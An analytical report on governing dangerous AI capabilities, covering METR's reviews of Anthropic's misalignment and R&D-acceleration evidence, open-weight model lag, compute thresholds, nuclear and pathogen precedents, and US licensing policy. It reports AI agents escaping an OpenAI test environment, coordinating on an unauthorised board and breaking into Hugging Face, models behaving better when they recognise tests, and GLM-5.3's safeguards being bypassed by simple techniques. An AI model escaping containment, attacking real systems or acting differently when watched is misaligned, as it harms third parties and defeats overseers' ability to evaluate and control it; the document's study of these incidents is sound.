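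Tests for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) face an extra difficulty because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in a March 2026 review of Anthropic's evidence on sabotage that such awareness may weaken the results of alignment tests (METR, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

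In October, METR reviewed that report's claim that misalignment posed little risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as their best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

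The reviewers based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find weaknesses in the argument but not dangers that the company had missed or left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers' agreement is only temporarily reassuring. If the models are safe because of what they can't do, the argument weakens as they become more capable, and better safeguards or evidence will have to replace it.

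#### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI systems speed up AI research, every other test has less time to work. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and crude to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating any important field.

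Later that year, METR got much better access. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computation and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

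The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range of results:

| Analysis | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

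A change of pace is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain and its cause even more so. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of the data concern tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work might be slower.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. As in arms control, the data that would prove how fast a laboratory is moving would also help its rivals. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and list what was missing.

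The assessment also led to a disagreement about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models rather than anything it had observed in current ones.

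Naming the sign in advance evidently did some good, since the company had to take a public position on it. But if the July models had crossed the threshold, the warning came almost four months late, and outsiders with unusual access had to raise the possibility.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. A general reason is that once models pass nearly all of a test, evaluators know only that the ability is above the top of their scale. A harder test may need tasks that take skilled people days or weeks. In the terms of the 2024 model, sensitivity may be falling at the levels AI is about to reach.

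### When the test itself does harm

Testing for dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a break-in lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluators would score them.

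The test revealed a dangerous ability, but partly by letting the agents use it on a real company. A test of whether agents can break into computer systems is only as safe as its containment, which the designers have to choose before they know how strong it needs to be. Biologists face a similar problem when they study a dangerous pathogen, except that agents, unlike pathogens, can look for a way out.

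The incident also exposed a gap in what developers measure. The agents achieved things together that they couldn't have achieved alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Kasirzadeh had warned two years earlier that safety policies judged models one at a time. Testing a single agent would probably have underestimated what 700 could do together.

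There were warning signs before the break-in. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that agents began escaping controls inside OpenAI in May and reached the internet soon afterwards, but that the company disclosed little until the end of July, so outsiders had no chance to respond to these early incidents. The public learned how serious the break-in had been only when METR published its findings in late August. A rule requiring developers to report incidents within hours or days would have helped, as long as it also covered incidents inside their own systems.

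#### Have such incidents changed policy?

The incidents have changed what companies do. OpenAI announced improvements to its training, supervision and incident response, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), though the post criticises the company for reflecting too little on its own decisions. Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Cotra adds that the incidents and the pace of progress had persuaded some researchers and industry leaders that AI development as a whole should slow down soon.

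Governments have mostly relied on existing laws. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither step requires government review of a model before release.

This response is stronger than Yudkowsky's 2017 essay would suggest, but weaker than the one a fire alarm would produce. The companies slowed down voluntarily and can speed up again when they choose. The break-in and the acceleration in AI progress also happened in the same few months, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the reaction.

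### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, which an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in full in January 2025, calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". If they act before the evidence is strong, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, the danger may arrive before they are ready, and some kinds of harm may no longer be preventable.

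A government reading the novice trial in early 2026 would have had little reason to restrict AI models, because the models had made no significant difference in it. If a later trial finds a large effect, people will probably have been using the models for months by the time the results are published. If the models are open-weight, nobody will be able to recall the copies.

The report describes two ways to ease the dilemma. One is to agree beforehand which evidence will trigger which measures, so that decisions take less time. Capability thresholds serve this purpose, but they work only as well as the tests do. The other is to require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model, so that uncertainty counts against release.

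The second approach fits catastrophic risks better, but METR's reviews suggest that nobody can yet do it properly. Anthropic has gone beyond vague assurances and published some of its reasoning, but evaluators who agreed with its conclusions still found the evidence inadequate. A regulator who demanded a convincing demonstration of safety might have to block every leading model, while accepting less would mean relying on expert judgement. Cotra argues that companies should publish much more of their evidence, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers can't develop standards from judgements they can't examine. Publishing more would help, although some of the most informative evidence is also what competitors most want to see.

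The usual argument for waiting, that the evidence will improve, may not hold for AI. Each new generation of models makes existing tests less informative and may be better at detecting when it is being tested. A government that waits could therefore face a more dangerous technology and know less about what it can do.

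## Can anyone keep track of dangerous knowledge as it spreads?

Inspectors can count plutonium, and satellites can photograph a data centre. Knowledge of how to use them is much harder to track, because people who share it still have it.

Written knowledge, such as a paper, a blueprint or a piece of code, spreads fastest. A copy costs almost nothing to make, and the original doesn't show how many copies exist. Tacit knowledge is skill learned by practice that written instructions do not fully convey. A biologist who can keep a difficult cell culture alive often can't explain everything that goes into it. This kind of skill mostly passes between people who work together, so outsiders can partly track its spread by tracking those people. People can also build knowledge into a tool, such as a calculator, so that its users no longer need the skill.

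In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) places AI research on a scale of availability that runs from the idea alone, through papers, training data and trained models, to a ready-made product. Each step leaves less for the next person to work out, so more people can do harm with the result. Hagendorff calls this fall in required skill "deskilling".

### The Nth Country Experiment

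In 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, wanted to know how easily another country could design a bomb. It hired physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design one from published sources. David Dobson and Robert Selden did most of the work. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, the type dropped on Nagasaki, partly because the simpler alternative seemed too easy. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's weapons scientists worked out what the result would have been.

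By 1967, after about three person-years of work, the two men had a design. The laboratory's full assessment is still secret, but *No Experience Necessary* (2003), by the journalist Dan Stober, reports they learned that a bomb built from it would probably have exploded with about the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

So by the 1960s, written knowledge was enough for capable physicists to design a crude bomb. They didn't have to build it, though, so they never had to obtain plutonium, cast it or shape the explosives around it. The weapons scientists also spared them the failed experiments that teach people much of their practical skill.

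### Skill that can be lost

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the opposite case in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). American weapons designers told them in interviews that computer models didn't fully capture how a bomb behaves. Designers relied on judgement that took years to learn from experienced colleagues and from nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a whole generation of designers retired without training successors, the world would in a sense have uninvented nuclear weapons. Someone could invent them again, but would need much more than written instructions.

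The Soviet atomic bomb programme offers some evidence that a detailed description of a weapon is not enough to reproduce it quickly. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union such a description of the American plutonium bomb, yet the Soviet Union took about four years after the war to test a copy, longer than the original had taken. This delay is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Soviet programme spent much of that time finding uranium and building reactors.

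A better example came in the 2000s, when the United States needed to make more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for an ageing warhead. GAO, the congressional audit agency, reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Relearning it cost $69 million and delayed the work by about a year.

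The two sides are partly discussing different weapons. Dobson and Selden designed a crude first bomb, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi's designers worked on compact, reliable warheads, which take far more skill. Neither side's evidence suggests that anyone could have tracked the written knowledge. Governments could tolerate this because a design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which they could track to some extent.

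### Keeping written knowledge secret

The United States has tried to control the written part anyway. Under its Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In theory, the rule covers a private citizen who works out such information in a public library.

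In 1979, the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the ban was lawful. The case also shows a drawback of going to court, since suing to stop an article suggests that its contents are right.

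Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. Supporters of publication replied that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for in birds. Nobody found a workable way to send the details only to the people who needed them. In March 2012 the board accepted revised versions of both papers, which appeared in full by June.

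In both cases, officials intervened only after several people had copies of the information. Fouchier had described his results at a conference months before the board made its request.

### When the tool supplies the skill

AI can turn tacit knowledge into a tool. Breaking into a computer system used to take someone with years of practice, because knowing that a program has a flaw isn't enough to build a working attack. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, describes the company's Claude Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave only selected users access. About five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai had an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, that could also build complete attacks.

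Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Software companies often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update. Skilled readers could always use this written knowledge to work out where to look for the flaw, but with the model, readers no longer need that skill.

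Safeguards are not much of an obstacle. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells competing models, so it has an interest in this result, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience with two earlier Chinese models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one of them occasionally refused a task, and the testers got round this by asking again.

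It is less clear how much harm follows. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert repeats a view he had published a few weeks earlier, that the spread of open models looks more like an acceleration of existing risks than a step change. More than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He points out that an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious website. By the end of October, after a wave of serious vulnerabilities, Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous. A month or two is too short to settle the question, particularly since successful intruders have good reason to keep quiet.

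AI has done less to replace manual skill. In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI models did not significantly change how many beginners completed the core tasks. Tacit knowledge is therefore probably still a stronger barrier to making a biological virus than to writing a computer virus.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released. But outsiders can estimate when a capability will first appear in one by measuring how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

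Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

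Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October, between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April).

The two figures concern different models and come from different points in the release cycle, so they don't show that hacking ability spreads at half the speed of other abilities. Epoch AI published its estimate before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The lag also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out.

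Other measurements show that the lag between open and closed models depends heavily on the tests. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared an earlier Z.ai model with closed ones in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and found a shorter lag in cybersecurity than in general. AISI tested the same model and found that it did comparatively worse on long simulated attacks than on short tasks. One of the attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the newest open model performed about as well as a closed model from June.

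| Measured by | Open-weight model | General lag | Lag in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December | |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January | 4 months on average | |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on long ones |
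| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | | About 5 months at release, on long tasks |

The last row suggests that the difference between the models is only part of the explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on a general index and about five months behind on long attacks, so open models may be weakest at long tasks. Public tests may also overstate their abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't have trained for.

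Even a rough estimate of the lag helps defenders, who can expect anyone with the right hardware to have a dangerous ability within about half a year of a closed model gaining it. Few other warning signs for dangerous technology are this regular. The warning may be getting shorter, though. In cybersecurity, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, compared with 4 to 7 months in July 2026. The need for specialised hardware doesn't limit access for long either. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from at most a year earlier.

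### How thresholds erode

Open-weight models spread abilities that someone has already trained. Better methods also make it cheaper to train a new model with the same abilities, which weakens any rule based on a compute threshold. If *C* is the computation an ability needs today, and methods improve by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it needs:

C ÷ rᵗ

In Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting advanced AI development, cites estimates of *r* from 3 to 60. For an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today, the two ends of this range give very different results:

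| | *r* = 3 | *r* = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed after 1 year | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| After 2 years | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²² |
| After 3 years | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Time until it falls below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| Time until eight H100 chips could do it in 100 days | 6 years | 1.6 years |

The times in the last row are for chips running at full speed. Chips run slower in practice, so the true times would be somewhat longer. Still, no known method could reliably find every cluster that small.

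The top of the range is hard to believe over several years. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. If *r* had been 60 since then, matching GPT-4 in March 2026 would have taken about 10²⁰ operations, roughly a twentieth of what the far weaker GPT-2 needed in 2019. Although a rate of 60 probably shouldn't be compounded for three years, it may describe how quickly followers catch up on some abilities, since they can copy the leaders' methods and train on the answers of stronger models.

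The bottom of the range may be too low. It is close to the finding of Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But they measured how well models predict text rather than how well they do dangerous tasks, and most of their data came from before developers began training models to reason at length.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the extremes. If the requirement fell tenfold each year, after three years it would be 10²³ operations, which eight H100s could just about perform in 100 days. A government could keep lowering its threshold, but each cut would cover more harmless projects and cause more false alarms.

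### What cannot be undone

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and rates how easily they could reverse each one. Four are reversible, including political influence by AI companies and states' refusal to accept verification. Six are difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips that nobody tracks. Barnett rates five as almost impossible to reverse:

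- continued algorithmic progress
- new kinds of AI that need far less training computation, or that gain dangerous abilities by running for longer
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of models that can copy themselves and run without human help

All five are either written knowledge or knowledge built into a tool. The difficulty of tracking such knowledge is clearest for a trained model. A government that ordered its deletion would have no way to prove to a rival that every copy was gone. Training puts copies on many chips and saves earlier versions, and the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer could keep a secret copy more easily than any thief could steal one. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so monitors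 would have to watch far smaller sites.

If people have downloaded the model, deleting it is no longer an option. For a dangerous model that could spread by itself, Barnett mentions research into remedies as extreme as shutting down the global internet, but doubts that even these would be enough.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Barnett gives little argument for the rating for algorithmic progress. MacKenzie and Spinardi's work suggests a partial exception. A method that has never left one company and depends on the experience of a few dozen people could fade once they stopped working on it. It is hard to see how this could happen to a method already in published papers and code.

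Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is also very broad. It includes any model that someone could modify into one that helps to build a dangerous successor, and some existing models may already qualify. Barnett accepts that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. This argument is persuasive for cheap precautions, such as tracking chips, but weaker for expensive ones, because "we may not see the line until we have crossed it" is equally true at every stage of development.

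### Discoveries that give no warning

A dangerous discovery can also appear with no outside sign. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was meant to resist attack by future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

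Halving a key's strength makes it far easier to break, because the strength is the exponent in the number of steps needed. A key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take only 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody had put it into use, so the attack did no harm.

The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. It needed no special building, materials, new staff or large training run, and from outside it would have looked like any other use of an AI model. Only Anthropic could have known about it before the announcement. If a hostile group had made the same discovery after HAWK came into use, there might have been no sign of it even afterwards, because a well-forged signature looks the same as a genuine one.

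In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid but saw no immediate threat. Perhaps the only public hint before the announcement came shortly beforehand, but after the discovery, when the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to newer standards faster.

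The two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that others with similar models could do the same. The announcement may also help them a little. It released only the bare idea on Hagendorff's scale, but people who know that a weakness exists will search harder for it. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether a third group has already found it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

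In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if a discovery were both devastating and easy to use. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been one if people had been able to make them from household materials.

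The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. As things stand, governments can't reliably prevent small groups from doing illegal things in secret, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and among billions of people there are always a few who would destroy a great deal if they could. Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

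| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few individuals or small groups can cause it | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | Powerful states gain a strong incentive to use a devastating weapon, for example by striking first | "Safe first strike" |
| 2b | A great many people each have a reason to do slight damage, which adds up to devastation | "Worse global warming" |
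| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people trigger it by accident | "Surprising strangelets" |

Only type 1 would require surveillance, because stopping every small group would take what Bostrom calls extremely effective preventive policing. He imagines everyone on Earth wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that sends encrypted recordings to computers. If the software detects something suspicious, a human officer reviews the recording and decides whether to send someone. The name is ironic, and Bostrom presents the system as what surviving such a technology might require, not as a recommendation. For types 2a and 2b, he discusses stronger global governance as the remedy.

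One objection is that nobody has shown that a type 1 black ball, a technology that makes mass destruction easy for small groups, is possible. Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown this, but he argues that we have no good reason to rule it out, since humanity has avoided such a technology mostly by luck. But destruction has usually been harder than published instructions make it seem, as Aum Shinrikyo found, and people also invent defences. AI weakens this objection to the extent that it gives such groups the skill they lack.

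The surveillance would also have to be almost perfect. Suppose that 1,000 people are each preparing an attack that could devastate civilisation, and that the system has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping them all is about 1 in 23,000. For a 90% chance of stopping them all, the system would need a 99.99% chance of stopping each one. With only ten attackers, 99% would be enough, so the reliability needed depends heavily on how many people have both the skill and the wish to attack. False alarms may be a smaller problem. One per million people a day would mean about 8,000 a day worldwide, which a large police force could probably handle.

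Many people will find the danger of abuse more persuasive than the arithmetic. A government that could watch everyone all the time could also make itself impossible to remove, which Bostrom acknowledges might itself be a catastrophe. Universal surveillance would also give more power to governments, which would be the hardest organisations to watch and have run the largest dangerous programmes so far, including the Soviet biological weapons programme.

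Even a trustworthy and nearly perfect system could look only for dangers that somebody had already recognised. It might catch a person assembling a known weapon, but it would do little about a type 0 technology, where nobody involved is doing anything suspicious. An officer who watched the researcher behind the HAWK attack for all 60 hours would have seen someone working at a computer.

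## Should dangerous work need a licence, or be banned?

Under monitoring, dangerous work continues until a monitor finds it. Under licensing, nobody may begin or continue the work without an authority's permission, so developers have to come forward and show that it is safe. If the evidence is unclear, the authority can refuse a licence, whereas a monitor usually has no grounds for stopping anyone.

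Licensing makes the lead-time condition easier to meet, because the authority can study the danger and reach a decision before the work starts. It also creates an offence that is easier to prove. An inspector who finds an unlicensed reactor can have it shut down without showing that anybody meant to make a bomb.

Licensing doesn't make anyone better at telling dangerous work from harmless work. In the earlier example of 10,000 projects, 10 of them dangerous, suppose reviewers make mistakes 5% of the time in each direction. If everybody applies, they will refuse about 500 harmless projects and approve an average of 0.5 of the 10 dangerous ones. A monitor with the same error rates would also raise about 500 false alarms, but these would take up investigators' time, whereas a wrongly refused applicant loses the project.

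Some people won't apply for a licence, so reviewers will never see their projects. These are probably the people with the most to hide. A licensing authority therefore still needs monitors to look for unlicensed work.

### Nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories

American law requires permission both to run a nuclear power plant and to keep the most dangerous pathogens. The two systems follow the same steps:

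| Step | Nuclear power plant | High-risk pathogen laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any civilian power reactor | Possessing, using or transferring a pathogen or toxin on an official list |
| Application | To the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before construction and before operation | To the health or agriculture department, before the material arrives |
| Evidence | An analysis showing how the plant would cope with specified accidents | Plans for safety, security and emergencies, plus FBI checks on everyone with access |
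| Conditions | Limits on temperature and pressure, and a list of equipment that must work | Named people, rooms, pathogens and types of work |
| Inspection | Inspectors stationed at the plant | Visits at least every three years, and a duty to report losses and releases |
| Withdrawal | The commission can order a shutdown or revoke the licence | The department can suspend or revoke the registration |

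Both systems have missed serious dangers. In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, nearly the same sequence of faults and mistakes began at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators realised their mistake in time, and the reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no damage. Both plants had licences and the regulator knew about the first incident, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

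The Davis-Besse nuclear plant came close to a serious accident in 2002. The regulator's staff suspected cracks in the lid of the reactor vessel and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001, but then let the company keep running it until mid-February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a liner about a centimetre thick to hold in the cooling water. The company had given the regulator false information about its earlier inspections, and later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. An authority that relies on developers for evidence can be misled in the same way.

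The pathogen rules have failed mostly at the boundary of what they cover. For about a decade, an American army laboratory at Dugway, Utah, sent out anthrax samples that it believed it had killed with radiation. The rules didn't cover killed samples, so the recipients didn't need to register. Some of the bacteria were still alive. By the time a private company noticed in 2015, almost 200 laboratories had received samples from suspect batches.

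The operators of a laboratory in Reedley, California, never asked for permission. A local official discovered the laboratory in December 2022 after spotting a garden hose coming out of the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse. The warehouse held containers labelled with the names of diseases and about a thousand mice.

In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, escaped from the Pirbright research site in Britain, probably through old drains, and reached nearby farms. The ministry that licensed the site also paid for much of its research, which gave the ministry a reason to be lenient.

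These failures don't show that the plants and laboratories would have been safer without licences. The United States has had no reactor accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, though better training and equipment may have contributed as much as licensing. Engineers broadly agree on what evidence an applicant for a reactor licence should provide, but there is no such agreement for AI.

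### The 2023 proposal for AI

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published the most detailed early plan, *Frontier AI Regulation*. Some of them worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, companies that such rules would have covered.

They gave three reasons why ordinary product regulation wouldn't be enough. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model after release, and models can spread quickly through publication or theft. They proposed that governments should:

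1. have experts write safety standards, covering risk assessment before release, outside testing and monitoring afterwards;
2. make developers register and report, so that regulators can see what is under way;
3. enforce the standards, either by punishing violations or by requiring a licence.

A licence could cover the release of a model or, more strictly, its training. The choice matters because a model can cause harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a licence for release alone would not have prevented the break-in.

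Governments have mostly required AI developers to disclose information rather than obtain a licence. A US executive order of October 2023 made developers report very large training runs but gave officials no power to block them, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A California law passed later that year requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. China has come closest to a licence. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, though the assessment is mainly concerned with political content.

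### Executive Order 14409

Trump's own policy changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. On 2 June, he signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a review in four steps:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of cyber ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above it and so count as "covered frontier models".
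2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Participation is voluntary. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

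Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, and that the order sets no limit on how long the model may stay with them alone. Many people took the period to be a delay before public release. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner.

The review is a narrow way of catching dangers early, since its tests cover cyber ability and the order doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Thirty days looks short, given that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to answer one question about the pace of the company's research. An earlier draft of the order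 reportedly allowed 90 days, but the industry objected.

### Is the American system a licence in practice?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It launched the model widely on 9 July, after Axios reported that the administration had approved it.

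Officials finished the detailed framework for the reviews by the August deadline but didn't publish it. On 4 August, they went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. After the action against Anthropic, other developers had reason to treat a government request as an order. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the result a system of "soft compliance", because a company can't really refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk (reported in 高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

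The law firm Ropes & Gray had predicted a milder version of this when the order came out. Voluntary schemes that most of an industry joins tend to become the expected standard, so a company that stays out may face informal pressure.

Strictly speaking, the United States still has no licence for AI models, because no published rule forbids releasing one without permission. But developers seem to behave as if they needed permission. This arrangement is less predictable than a licence, because the threshold is secret, outsiders don't know what evidence is enough, and there is no published way to appeal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", and says that even the administration doesn't seem to know.

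The critics base their case on a few weeks in which the government intervened against two companies. OpenAI might have agreed to a limited release anyway, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, the government has refused to release documents that support the critics' view.

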